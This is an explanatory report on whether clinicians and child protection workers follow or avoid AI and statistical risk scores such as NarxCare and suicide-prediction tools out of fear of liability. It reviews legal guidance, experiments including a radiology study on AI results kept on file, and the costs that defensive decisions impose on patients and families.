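The traditional test also still applies in England, according to a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which gives guidance on how existing law applies to new technology. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) adds that NHS trusts have a duty of care they cannot delegate. A trust therefore remains answerable to the patient even if it relied on a supplier's system.

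The state indemnity schemes cover care that involves AI, and NHS Resolution tells hospitals to use AI to support clinical judgment, not replace it, unless a system is explicitly authorised to do more. Staff are covered even when they use AI in ways their employer has not approved, provided they are treating NHS patients as part of their job. The schemes don't cover the defence of criminal charges of gross negligence. An English hospital doctor therefore has less to fear financially from a claim than the experiments might suggest, although she could still face a complaint, an investigation or damage to her reputation.

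Manufacturers may be liable for faulty products, but it is unclear whether this covers software. The Medical Protection Society warns that UK law does not clearly define AI systems as products, so clinicians could bear all the liability for a defective one (New Law Journal, *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*). The Society defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in the matter. The rules may change, since a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare published its report in September 2026, which NHS Resolution welcomed (Edmunds, 2026, *NHS Resolution supports publication of national AI Commission report*).

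None of this obliges an English doctor to do what an AI system recommends. Berz argues that better average accuracy should not create such a duty, partly because a system that beats the average doctor may be no better than a particular doctor treating a particular patient. Berz would expect a doctor to justify an override only if the hospital is using the system lawfully, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it gave its advice. Even then, she could defend an override with a good reason, such as evidence that the system performs badly on patients like hers, but not with unease alone. Berz is proposing how courts should reason, but the proposal builds on how they already treat clinical guidelines.

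Following an endorsed system would normally count as reasonable care, but Berz does not think it should always protect the doctor. Suppose an AI system for detecting brain tumours finds nothing, and the doctor orders no further tests. She could be negligent for trusting the system if the patient's symptoms pointed to a tumour, or if the manufacturer had warned that it was unreliable for such patients. An English court might therefore find a doctor negligent for the kind of deference that the mock jurors seemed to favour.

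Italian law raises similar problems. In *Defensive medicine in the era of artificial intelligence*, Natale (2025) predicts that some doctors will order extra tests or refuse to use AI at all, while others will write long justifications each time they accept or reject its advice. Natale thinks manufacturers should be responsible for errors by highly autonomous systems, but that a doctor who refuses to use a suitable system without good reason may be negligent. If courts agree, avoiding AI could also expose doctors to liability.

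Much may depend on what the doctor wrote down. English judges can draw conclusions against a party who had a duty to keep a record and didn't. In a workplace noise case that Berz cites, an employer had failed to take the required measurements, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably. Berz thinks courts could treat missing records of an AI system's output in the same way. The EU's AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to keep the systems' logs for at least six months, and NHS Resolution already advises hospitals to help staff document their clinical reasoning alongside their use of AI. A written reason may be a doctor's best defence for an override, but having to write one makes overriding more work, as override forms do in child protection.

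## Do clinicians follow risk scores to protect themselves?

There is little direct evidence that doctors follow risk scores to protect themselves, though they have good reason to worry that someone will use a score against them. Many American doctors fear prosecution over opioid prescriptions, and some patients say they were refused treatment because of a score. Nobody has established how many of those refusals were defensive. Doctors discussing hypothetical cases have also said they would worry about dismissing a computer's suicide warning. The closest thing to a proper test is a radiology experiment with five readers, which found a small effect.

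### How prescription records become an overdose score

Every US state runs a prescription drug monitoring programme, a database of the opioids and other controlled drugs that pharmacies have dispensed to each patient. Most programmes require doctors or pharmacists to check the database before prescribing or dispensing (Kabella, Apollonio and colleagues, 2025, *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024*). A long list of prescriptions takes time to read, so Bamboo Health sells software called NarxCare that condenses it into scores. One of these, the Overdose Risk Score, runs from 0 to 999 and estimates the patient's risk of dying from an accidental overdose.

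Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the model for *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, using a technical description that Bamboo Health released in September 2023. The inputs include the total dose of opioids the patient has received over the past one and two years, the number of prescriptions above a high daily dose, the number of doctors who wrote them and the number of pharmacies that filled them. Bamboo Health matched more than 5,000 people in a Midwestern state who had died of accidental overdoses, by age and gender, to 500,000 patients who had received controlled drugs and had not died of an overdose. It then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each input a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

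Such a model will give a high risk score to someone who collects pills from five doctors to misuse them. It may also give a high score to a cancer patient who gets prescriptions from a surgeon, an oncologist and a pain specialist, because the database shows who wrote each prescription but not the diagnosis.

Outside researchers know little about how well the live score works. By 2023, three public studies had covered some patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. According to McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, these studies found the score somewhat predictive of opioid problems and about as good as simpler lists of warning signs. No study had measured how the score affects patients or prescribing. Bamboo Health's *Pharmacy Validation Study NarxCare One Pager* (2022) highlights a study's description of NarxCare as an effective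 "initial universal prescription opioid-risk screener", but that study compared the scores with patients' own answers to a questionnaire about drug use, not with overdoses.

The company's figures are much more impressive. It reports a precision of 0.75, meaning that three quarters of the patients the model flagged died. Wang and colleagues' figures also imply that the model caught about 57% of the deaths. If the company tested the model on the same mix of people it used to build it, with about one death per 100 patients, then among 10,000 patients the model would have flagged 57 of the 100 who died and only about 19 of the 9,900 who did not. That would be an extraordinary result for a formula based on a few facts about prescriptions.

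Wang and colleagues could not come close to matching it. Their versions had a precision of between 0.01 and 0.32, even after they added facts about patients' neighbourhoods and tried more complex models. They suggest that the company may have used unpublished inputs or processing steps, or that information about the outcome may have leaked into the data used to build the model. However, they were not testing the live score, and they had no overdose deaths to predict. They instead predicted addiction treatment in California's prescription records and opioid-related diagnoses in insurance claims, and the published inputs may predict those outcomes less well.

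Mock jurors in the radiology experiments were more forgiving when they knew how often the AI was wrong. NarxCare's error rate has not been independently established, so a doctor blamed for overriding it could not give jurors that information.

A low score may also be a poor guide to safety. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, has its own opioid risk score. *External Validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* (2026) found that it ranked primary care patients well, with an area under the curve of 0.815, but had very low sensitivity. Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk* reports that it flagged only about 8% of the patients who went on to overdose or receive a diagnosis of opioid use disorder. A doctor could therefore point to the absence of a warning in about nine out of ten of these cases.

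NarxCare remains in wide use. Kabella and colleagues, relying on a company report, say it was in 52 of 54 monitoring programmes by 2025. Wang and colleagues say it is integrated into statewide programmes in over 20 states, which may be a narrower count. In April 2023 a campaign group, the Center for US Policy, petitioned the FDA to treat NarxCare as a misbranded medical device and recall it. FDA guidance treats software that produces a risk score for a disease as a device needing oversight, but Wang and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that tools like NarxCare could still reach the market without prior review.

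### Fear of prosecution and refused prescriptions

An American doctor who prescribes opioids could face criminal charges or lose her licence or her registration to prescribe controlled drugs, as well as face a malpractice claim. Law enforcement agencies can also use prescription monitoring databases. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court made convictions harder by requiring prosecutors to prove that a doctor knew or intended that her prescriptions were unauthorised, but an investigation can do a lot of damage even without a conviction.

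Nobody is likely to prosecute a clinician for leaving a patient in pain. In the threshold model, she therefore has much more to lose by prescribing to someone who overdoses than by refusing someone who would have been safe. If she expects a high score on file to make an overdose look worse, she will refuse patients at even lower levels of risk. Refusing a patient when she thinks it is bad for them would be avoidance behaviour.

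Bamboo Health's guidance does little to tell a clinician how to respond reasonably to a NarxCare overdose score. Its *NarxCare & the Overdose Risk Score* (2023) describes the software as a source of information for "informed" prescribing and dispensing decisions. McElfresh and colleagues found marketing material that presented the score as a way of "raising awareness" and not a basis for clinical decisions, while user guides recommended specific actions for specific score ranges. A clinician who ignores one of those recommendations has departed from written advice if the patient overdoses, but if she follows it and the patient suffers, the marketing material suggests she should not have relied on the score.

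There are credible reports of patients being turned away. In 2021 *WIRED* described women with endometriosis, chronic pain and other complex conditions who reportedly could not get pain medication because of high NarxCare scores. The legal scholar Jennifer Oliva has warned that scores based on prescription records could harm people with complex pain, disabilities or poor insurance. *Automated opioid risk scores* draws on her work to explain that much can depend on the score, because it is meant to inform both the doctor's choice of treatment and the pharmacist's decision to dispense the drug. In 2022 the president of the California Society of Addiction Medicine and 21 colleagues raised similar concerns with the state.

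These sources overlap, however, because the Californian letter and several academic papers cite the *WIRED* article. They add expert concern but not a new set of cases. McElfresh and colleagues also cite research in which some clinicians used prescription records to justify refusing treatment or dropping a patient from their practice. That is better evidence of what clinicians do, but it concerns the records, which clinicians could read before the scores existed.

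It is also hard to tell why a clinician refused. A senior pharmacy director testified in 2021 that pharmacists might make "knee-jerk" decisions based on the score alone, which sounds more like automation bias than fear. Others may refuse because they believe the patient is in danger. Patients often suspect self-protection. In *Opioid‐related policy changes*, a study of Australians taking opioids for chronic pain, a man called Jim said that health workers feared losing their registration and that patients were "just a liability to them". His experience did not involve NarxCare, and he could only guess at the workers' motives, but it suggests that patients can feel treated as a professional risk even without an American-style score.

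Studies of prescribing before and after monitoring programmes began have mixed results. In *Effect of a Prescription Drug Monitoring Program on Emergency Department Opioid Prescribing*, doctors in one emergency department gave opioids to 51.3% of 12,058 patients with pain before the programme and 47.9% of 14,745 afterwards. They prescribed less often for severe pain but more often for mild pain. A doctor worried about scrutiny would probably do roughly the opposite, because an opioid for mild pain is harder to justify. *Impact of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Postpartum Opioid Prescribing Practices* found no significant change in prescribing after low-risk pregnancies. Both studies concern access to prescription records, so neither can isolate the effect of a score.

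Fear of blame is therefore a plausible reason for some refusals to prescribe, but the evidence that NarxCare adds to that fear is weak. It would help to study whether prescribing changed differently for patients with high and low scores after NarxCare was introduced.

The response a tool recommends could matter as much as the risk score. The Veterans Health Administration uses a model called STORM to estimate patients' risk of an overdose or a suicide-related event. Its screen lists safeguards based on clinical guidelines, and staff are expected to review the cases of patients in the highest risk tier. A doctor can therefore show that she acted on a high score without refusing the prescription. McElfresh and colleagues contrast STORM with NarxCare partly because researchers have tested STORM's effects on patients and care in randomised studies.

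### Why most suicide warnings are false alarms

Suicide is rare even among patients whom doctors worry about, so even a seemingly accurate tool will mostly flag patients who won't die by suicide. Suppose that 50 of every 10,000 patients at a clinic die by suicide within a year. Suppose also that a tool performs well, flagging 80% of those who will die and only 20% of those who won't.

| | Die by suicide within a year | Do not | Total |
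|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 40 | 1,990 | 2,030 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 7,960 | 7,970 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 2,030 flagged patients die, or about 2%. The flag is still informative, because the death rate among the other patients is about 0.13%. But a doctor who judged every flagged patient to be safe would be right 98 times in 100. If she saw 50 flagged patients a year, she could expect about one a year to die with a warning on file.

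Some doctors worry about liability if they disagree with a risk tool and the patient comes to harm. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* reports interviews from early 2022 with 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors in one health system in the American Midwest. The interviewers described hypothetical uses of AI, including a tool that identifies patients at risk of suicide. One family doctor imagined talking to a flagged patient, concluding that he was not acutely suicidal, and then learning that he had killed himself. The doctor wondered whether the flag would "show some type of liability."

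Another family doctor complained that if the tool identified a patient but there was no counsellor to send him to, the warning would be useless and would leave the doctor with a known risk and no good way to respond. A psychiatrist expected screening tools in general to lead doctors to refer some patients to specialists who would find nothing abnormal. Such a referral could be defensive if the first doctor thought it pointless, but she might also refer a patient because she was unsure or because a specialist had more time to talk to him.

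The interviews are good evidence that some doctors expect to be penalised for overriding a tool. They are much weaker evidence of how doctors behave, because nobody in the study had to make a decision about a real patient. Several doctors also hoped AI would help them notice things they had missed.

England has done the most to discourage this kind of prediction. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, NICE tells clinicians not to use risk tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who can go home. As the worked example shows, a high score is weak evidence that a particular patient will die, and a low score can exclude someone who needs help. Even with the good tool in the example, a fifth of the deaths are among unflagged patients. NICE asks clinicians to concentrate on what each patient needs and how to keep them safe, whatever their predicted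 risk.

NHS England took the same approach in April 2025 in *Staying safe from suicide*, its guidance for mental health staff. The guidance asks staff to stop sorting patients into low, medium and high risk, and instead to work out with each patient what makes them unsafe and agree on a safety plan.

The guidance also means that an English clinician who discharges a patient because of a low score can no longer claim in her defence that she was following recommended practice. If she fears an inquest, she might still protect herself by admitting a patient she would rather treat at home, or by writing pages of notes that do not help him.

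### When the AI's answer stays on file

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) came close to testing what clinicians do when no one investigating later will learn the tool's answer. They asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decide each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer.

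In the first session the radiologists had no AI. In the other three, they saw "Normal" or "Abnormal" beside each image and believed an AI program had produced the result. The researchers had actually chosen the results, using the same ones in all three sessions, and had deliberately made 12 of the 90 wrong. In one session they told the radiologists that they would keep the AI's results, and in another that they would delete them. In the last they said they would keep the results, and they also drew a box around any area the AI had supposedly found suspicious.

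These are the radiologists' error rates on the 12 X-rays for which the AI was wrong:

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI's result was "Normal" | Needless scans when the AI's result was "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI results deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI results kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI results kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists went along with more of the AI's mistakes when they thought the results would stay on file, as we would expect if they feared leaving a record. For needless scans, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time. The evidence is weaker for missed cancers, where the figure is 13%.

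Most of the AI's influence, however, did not depend on whether the researchers kept its results on record. Wrong "Abnormal" results increased needless scans by about 35 percentage points when the results were kept and by 29 points when they were deleted. The radiologists had heard that the AI was fairly accurate, so they had a reason other than self-protection to give its results some weight.

The study had only five radiologists after Bernstein and colleagues excluded a sixth, who doubted the cover story and had not noticed whether the results were to be kept or deleted. In each session, each radiologist read eight X-rays with a false "Abnormal", for a total of 40 readings, so the difference of 5.5 points amounts to about two readings. The radiologists' initials also match those of six of the paper's co-authors, although the researchers did not tell them about the deception until the study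 was over.

The experiment could still understate the effect of a real medical record. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could sue over these X-rays. Deleting the AI's results removed the evidence that the radiologists had disagreed with the AI, but they still expected a senior colleague to compare their performance. Bernstein and colleagues assume that agreeing with an AI on record is legally safer, but they did not measure whether the radiologists were thinking about liability.

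Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with more readers. Later work has mostly confirmed that wrong advice misleads doctors, without varying the consequences they face. Sánchez (2026) reviews this research in *Augmentation or erosion?* and describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with a simulated AI. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The ratings affected no patients, so fear of a lawsuit is unlikely to explain the drop.

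In another study in the review, wrong advice impaired doctors' diagnoses about equally whether they thought it came from a human expert or from AI. In a small eye-tracking study, breast-screening readers' median detection rate for cancers that the AI had failed to flag fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Trust, uncertainty or inattention could produce all of these results.

### Doctors who overrule the AI

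Fear of liability can also make doctors wary of relying on AI. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten doctors, all of whom worried that colleagues would accept an AI's diagnosis without thinking, which could be negligent. One worried about how a record of her accepting or rejecting the AI's advice might affect her liability. Another said keeping to the hospital's guidelines "protects you from liability". If the guidelines and the AI disagree, a doctor who wants that protection may well ignore the AI.

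Theoretical models differ on whether liability pushes doctors to follow AI tools or avoid them. *Explainability matters* (2025) argues that when doctors cannot see how an AI reached its answer, liability rules may encourage them always to comply, however accurate it is. In *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), doctors use the AI too much for one group of patients when liability is low, because they are paid for using it. As liability rises, they become afraid and use it too little. When liability rises further, the manufacturer has to make the tool equally accurate for all groups, and doctors go back to using it too much. These predictions rest on assumptions about payment and blame, and nobody has yet tested them on practising doctors.

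*Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on doctors' attitudes, found that most doctors said they would rely on their own judgment or a colleague's if they disagreed with AI. It also found only four studies that explored liability and three that explored malpractice. Half of the 18 radiologists interviewed for *From resistance to reliance* said they were willing to take full responsibility for errors involving AI, though they may be less willing in practice.

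*Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a study of software used to prioritise chest X-rays in the National Health Service, suggests that clinicians' fear of disagreeing with a tool can fade with use. Before the software was introduced, liability was the radiologists' main legal and ethical concern, and one said it was making some colleagues feel "slightly vulnerable". Some were wary at first of disagreeing with the software but soon became comfortable overriding it. They knew the patient's history and could look at earlier images, while the software judged each X-ray in isolation. The evidence comes from a small group describing its own behaviour, and the study did not measure how often they overrode the software or whether they were right. But unlike the doctors who discussed hypothetical suicide warnings, they had seen results from a real system.

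Radiologists who have so far overridden the software without trouble may lose that confidence once they see a colleague sued whose disagreement with it is on file. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals now keep the AI's findings permanently on the images. It also cites a survey in which over 52% of breast radiologists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Sánchez notes that in September 2026 the ethicist Daniel Sokol reported that NHS Resolution had received its first negligence claims in which AI was a possible factor.

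## What does defensive use cost the people assessed?

A needless intervention can mean an unwelcome visit, years in foster care, an operation or the loss of a medicine. Nobody has measured these harms for defensive decisions alone. Researchers have instead studied borderline cases, where one professional would intervene and another would not, and where fear of blame is most likely to change the decision. Their results conflict. Investigations seem to have protected some high-scoring children in Pittsburgh, while foster care helped borderline children in Michigan and harmed them in Illinois and Sweden.

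### What a score of 20 means for 100 children

When a Douglas County team opens the tool, the screen shows the child's score and the share of children with that score who are predicted to enter foster care within 24 months. Eiermann and colleagues report that this share was 35% at a score of 20 and under 5% at scores below 9. The model therefore predicts that about 65 of every 100 children who score 20 will not enter care in that time.

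Investigations of the 65 children who never enter care may still be useful. A visit can help such a child, for instance by getting a parent into drug treatment, and may even be the reason the child stays at home. Some of the 35 who do enter care will do so after an incident that a visit today would not have prevented.

Staff would also have investigated many of the 100 without any pressure, so the effect of defensiveness depends on how many visits it adds. Before Douglas County had the tool, staff closed the reports on just over 40% of the top-scoring children, and 27% of those children were later reported again and entered care. A worker too frightened to close any such report would add about 40 visits per 100 children. About 11 of those visits would go to children who would have entered care after a new report, and 29 to children who would not.

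Caution is much less productive with the lowest-scoring children. Staff had investigated 46% of them, and only 0.3% of those entered care. A worker who investigated the other 54 in every 100 out of fear would probably not reach any child about to enter care.

### What an investigation does to a family

Grimon and Mills cite an estimate that about 37% of American children go through a child protection investigation before adulthood. A newer estimate, in Duke University's *Cumulative Risks of Child Welfare System Involvement in the United States, 2016-2023*, is 32.2%, with 9.0% of children ever having a confirmed finding of maltreatment and 3.6% entering foster care. So about 23 in every 100 children are investigated at least once but never have a confirmed finding. Some of these children were maltreated, but the investigator could not prove it.

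Parents interviewed by British researchers described investigations as personal attacks, and some felt the effects long after the case had closed. Even a polite visit is threatening, because an investigator can start the process of removing a child.

The threat may also protect children. The best evidence comes from Rittenhouse and colleagues, who compared children on either side of the threshold for investigation by default. According to Independent Women (2025), a conservative advocacy group that opposes limits on investigations, the chance of a Medicaid claim for an injury within 60 days of a report was 33% lower for children just above the threshold. The group also reports that they had 28% more check-ups with a paediatrician and 30% more immunisations. Rittenhouse and colleagues found similar effects for boys and girls and across races and ages. They think the investigation itself was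 responsible, since removals and the jailing of parents did not seem to explain the improvement.

A parent under investigation might also avoid taking an injured child to a doctor, because American doctors have to report suspected abuse. The extra check-ups count against this explanation but do not rule it out, since a worried parent might keep routine appointments but not take a bruised child to the emergency department. Sixty days is about as long as an investigation can last, so the study mostly covers a period when parents knew the agency was watching. The results apply to families near the top of the risk scale and may not hold for a family that scored 3.

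*Child Welfare Involvement and Health Outcomes in Infants With Prenatal Substance Exposure* (2026) gives more reason to worry that families avoid doctors. It used Pennsylvania records to compare siblings when only one had come to the agency's attention at birth. The siblings known to the agency had 20% fewer emergency visits of moderate or high complexity during their first year. But they also had 15% fewer on-time check-ups, the reverse of the Pittsburgh result. They may have had fewer emergency visits because they were safer at home or because their mothers were avoiding hospitals, and insurance claims are not enough to tell which.

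Parents may also benefit from the agency's involvement. *Effects of the Child Protection System on Parents* (Grimon, 2026) found that mothers used more mental health and addiction treatment in the year after an intervention. In a 2023 version, parents also came back to the agency less often for maltreatment. However, a past removal made parents, especially fathers, more likely to be involved with the agency later.

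### Who gets investigated

These harms and benefits fall unevenly by race. *What kind of “poverty” predicts CPS contact*, a study of income, hardship and race, cites national estimates that 53% of Black children come into contact with child protection during childhood, compared with 32% of Latino and 28% of white children. Contact has since become less common, but Black and Native American children still had the highest risks in 2023, according to Rutgers University–Newark's *Before the COVID-19 Pandemic, Children’s Likelihood of Coming in Contact* (2026).

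Poor families also have more contact with child protection agencies. Among Californians born in 1999, the rate for children on public insurance was more than twice that for privately insured children. Poverty brings real dangers, but it also affects who makes a report and why. In *The Tool We Have*, from the Council on Contemporary Families, a daycare director says her "quick, first red flag would be a lower-income family". A therapist with a heavy caseload reluctantly reported a Latina mother who had not followed treatment advice after her daughter's suicide attempt.

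A risk tool can make one needless investigation lead to another. On the Arkansas checklist, past investigations add to a family's score. If a worker orders an investigation only to protect herself, the family will look more dangerous the next time somebody reports it, and the next worker will have more to fear from closing the report.

Bilson, Featherstone and Martin report in *How child protection's 'investigative turn' impacts on poor and deprived communities* that investigations in England rose by 93% between 2009–10 and 2015–16, while referrals to councils rose by 6%. Findings of physical and sexual abuse hardly changed. Some of the extra investigations may have uncovered neglect or emotional abuse, but much of the burden fell on poor neighbourhoods.

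Unequal treatment can also leave children unprotected. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, studied more than 200,000 allegations in Michigan. Calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children who faced the same danger of further maltreatment at home. The gap was concentrated among children who were in danger, so part of the problem may be that the agency failed to remove white children who needed protection.

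Risk scores do not have to widen these gaps. In the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills, teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children much more often than other low-scoring children, while teams with the score investigated both groups at similar rates. The researchers could not detect a resulting increase in harm, though only 4% of the children in the trial were Black. In Northampton County, Baron and colleagues found no sign that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes. Workers who follow a low score to protect themselves may therefore also spare a family an unfair investigation.

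### Foster care for borderline children

Children who have been in foster care do worse as adults than their peers, but most had a worse start, so comparing the two groups doesn't show how foster care affected them. Economists get around this by looking for cases in which chance affected the decision to remove a child. Many agencies give each new case to the next investigator on a list. Some investigators recommend removal more often than others, so two similar children can have different chances of entering care depending on which investigator was next.

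Suppose a strict investigator removes 5 children in every 100 and a lenient one removes 3. Police later arrest 20.4 in every 100 of the children whose cases went to the strict investigator, and 20 in every 100 of those whose cases went to the lenient one. The two extra removals come with 0.4 extra arrests, so removal raised the chance of arrest by 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points, for the children whose removal depended on the investigator. Dividing by the small difference in removal rates also magnifies any error in the arrest figures.

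The estimate applies only to children at the margin of removal, whom the strict investigator would remove and the lenient one would leave at home. It does not cover children so badly injured that both would remove them. A frightened worker acts much like a strict one, so these studies are the best available guide to how her extra removals might affect children. However, a worker can also be strict out of conviction.

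Doyle (2007), in *Child Protection and Child Outcomes*, applied the method to school-age children in Illinois. Borderline children who entered care had more trouble with the law as juveniles, more teenage births and lower earnings than those who stayed at home. Doyle warned readers to treat the estimates with caution because they were so large. In *Child Protection and Adult Crime*, Doyle found that borderline children who stayed at home also had lower arrest rates as adults.

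*Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (Gross and Baron, 2021) found nearly the opposite in Michigan, using more than 200,000 investigations of school-age children between 2008 and 2016. Foster care reduced a borderline child's chance of being reported again as a victim of maltreatment by 13.2 percentage points, from 25.5%. It also raised daily school attendance by 6% and maths scores by 0.36 standard deviations, a large improvement. *Is There a Foster Care-To-Prison Pipeline?* (Baron and Gross, 2022), also on Michigan, found that foster care substantially reduced borderline children's chances of arrest and conviction as adults.

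The timing of the gains suggests that help for parents may explain them. Children spent an average of 19 months in care, and during that time they did no better or worse than similar children who had stayed at home. The gains appeared three to five years after the removal, when most of the children were back with their parents. Michigan gives parents treatment, parenting classes or counselling while their children are away, and parents whose first child had entered care were less likely to maltreat a child later. Gross and Baron therefore measured the effect of removal together with help for parents. An agency that removes more children in a panic, without enough staff to work with the parents, might not see the same gains.

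Illinois may also have run an unusually harmful system. Gross and Baron point out that children there stayed in care longer than in any other state at the time, and moved between foster homes more often than in all but two. Practice has also changed since then, and more children now go to live with relatives. Gross and Baron found less evidence that the children in borderline cases differed between the two states.

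The most alarming result comes from Sweden. *Surviving Childhood* (Helénsdotter, 2025) uses 21,597 court files from 2001 to 2019 on cases in which the parents or the child opposed removal. Courts assigned these cases to judges by rotation, and some judges approved removal more readily than others. For children whose removal depended on which judge they got, being removed added 6.8 percentage points to the risk of dying by the year they turned 19. Similar children who stayed at home had a 1.8% risk.

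Most of the extra deaths were suicides by children still in care. Among children old enough to harm themselves, suicides had already increased by the ninth month. In the months before that, removed children had fewer planned psychiatric appointments and more hospital stays for mental illness. Helénsdotter also read case notes and official investigations of unnatural deaths. Poor care, such as long gaps in psychiatric treatment or inadequate supervision, had contributed to more than half of these deaths. Violence or bad influence from other young people had contributed to a fifth.

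Swedish judges also provide a better natural experiment than American investigators in one respect. An investigator who is quick to remove children may also be quick to call the police or order services, and the method would mistake the effects of those choices for effects of foster care. A Swedish judge meets the family only at a hearing, if at all, and decides only whether to remove the child.

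We can still infer little from the Swedish result about a seven-year-old in dirty clothes. About half of the children in the sample had engaged in destructive behaviour such as crime, and some could end up in secure institutions. A caseworker, a supervisor and a local committee had already agreed that each child should leave home, so the judges disagreed only about the hardest of these cases. In the University of Gothenburg's announcement, *Research finds increased risk of suicide and crime after court-ordered child removal* (2024), Helénsdotter warns that Sweden should not stop court-ordered care because of these results, and that voluntary placements might have very different effects.

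### Patients who lose a medicine or gain an operation

A doctor's caution can be dangerous for a patient who depends on opioids. *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis* (Agnoli, Xing and colleagues, 2021) followed 113,618 Americans who had taken a stable, fairly high opioid dose for at least a year. After a doctor reduced the dose, patients had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal emergencies per 100 people a year, compared with 5.5 among patients without a reduction. The rates of mental health crises, such as depression or suicide attempts, were 7.6 and 3.3.

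That is about four extra emergencies of each type for every 100 patients followed for a year. The reductions may not have caused all of them, because doctors are more likely to cut the dose of a patient who already seems to be doing badly, and statistical adjustment cannot fully correct for that. High doses are dangerous too, and many reductions were probably good medicine. But a doctor who reduces a dose only because a risk score worries her cannot assume that the lower dose is safer for the patient.

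Some patients cannot find a doctor. Lagisetty, Healy and colleagues (2019) telephoned primary care clinics in Michigan on behalf of an imaginary patient who took opioids for chronic pain, and about 40% of the clinics would not take over the prescriptions. The researchers did not ask whether fear was the reason, and because the patient was imaginary, they could not show what happens to people who are refused. The consequences of avoidance are easier to see in emergencies. In Chester County, at least two people died on the long drive to a neurosurgeon in another county.

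Unnecessary tests cause harm more slowly. The clearest measurements come from South Korea, although doctors there offered the tests mainly as a cheap addition to routine health checks, not to avoid lawsuits. *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) reports that as ultrasound scans of the neck became popular, the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses rose to 15 times its 1993 level by 2011, but deaths from the disease did not change. The scans were finding tiny cancers that would never have made most of the patients ill.

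Almost everyone with a diagnosis had surgery to remove all or part of the thyroid. In insurance records for about 15,000 of these patients, 11% developed a hormone deficiency that upsets the body's calcium balance, and 2% had paralysed vocal cords. A doctor who orders a scan to protect herself could start a patient on the same path, from a harmless lump to a biopsy, an operation and a lasting injury. Most needless scans lead to nothing so serious. The military patients who could not sue had fewer tests, and their health was not measurably better or worse.

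### Which cases caution adds

Too little caution also hurts people, and often nobody connects the harm to the decision. Grimon and Mills calculated from Californian records for 2014 to 2019 that most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had an earlier report that the agency did not investigate. The fall in injuries in their own trial suggests that better choices about whom to visit can prevent some of this harm.

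Agencies cannot visit every family, so a defensive visit to one family can also mean that a child in another family doesn't get a visit they need. That child's family may never learn that anyone had reported them.

Official American counts of maltreatment deaths fell by 10% in 2024, the first substantial fall in over a decade, according to the University of New Hampshire (2026). Part of the fall came from a change of definition in Maryland, so it does not by itself show that the decline in investigations in the preceding years did no harm.

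We can combine the Douglas County figures with the losses from the earlier worked example, which were 1 unit for a needless visit and 9 for a missed harm. We use entry into care as a stand-in for harm and assume for now that a visit always prevents it.

| 100 extra visits to children with | Harms prevented | Gain | Cost of needless visits | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The highest score, whose reports staff would have closed | 27 | 243 | 73 | Gain of 170 |
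| The lowest score | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.7 | Loss of 97 |

A worker who investigates high-scoring families out of fear could therefore do more good than harm, even if she thinks each visit is a mistake. But if she investigates families regardless of their score, many of the added visits will be to low-scoring families, where they do almost no good.

The gain from visiting high-scoring families depends on how well visits work. If every visit that prevented no harm counted as needless, the extra visits would break even when they prevented 37% of the harms. The 33% fall in injury claims in Pittsburgh is close to that figure, so with these invented costs a modest difference in effectiveness would decide whether the extra caution was worthwhile. The gain would also shrink if workers got better at identifying which high-scoring families were safe, because the reports they still wanted to close would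 then include fewer children in danger.

After scandals in the United States, for every six extra removals of young children, agencies prevented roughly one hospital admission for injury. Some of the other five children could also have benefited if foster care worked as it did in Michigan, but all five might have ended up with worse prospects if it worked as it did in Illinois.

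## What reduces defensive use of risk tools?

The best evidence that an institution can make professionals less cautious comes from Kentucky, where judges demanded cash bail less often after a new law recommended leniency for most defendants. The judges could already find out each defendant's risk level, so the recommendation probably worked by protecting them from blame. Agencies and lawmakers could also change when staff see a score, how managers review decisions, or when patients can sue. Most of the evidence on those remedies comes from experiments in which participants faced no consequences for their decisions. Protecting professionals from blame is also risky, because they can then use a tool that is wrong to justify a bad decision.

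### Recommending caution less often

An agency decides which scores trigger a recommendation to investigate. McLaughlin and Spiess show that, under certain assumptions, a tool should make recommendations less often if staff are reluctant to override them.

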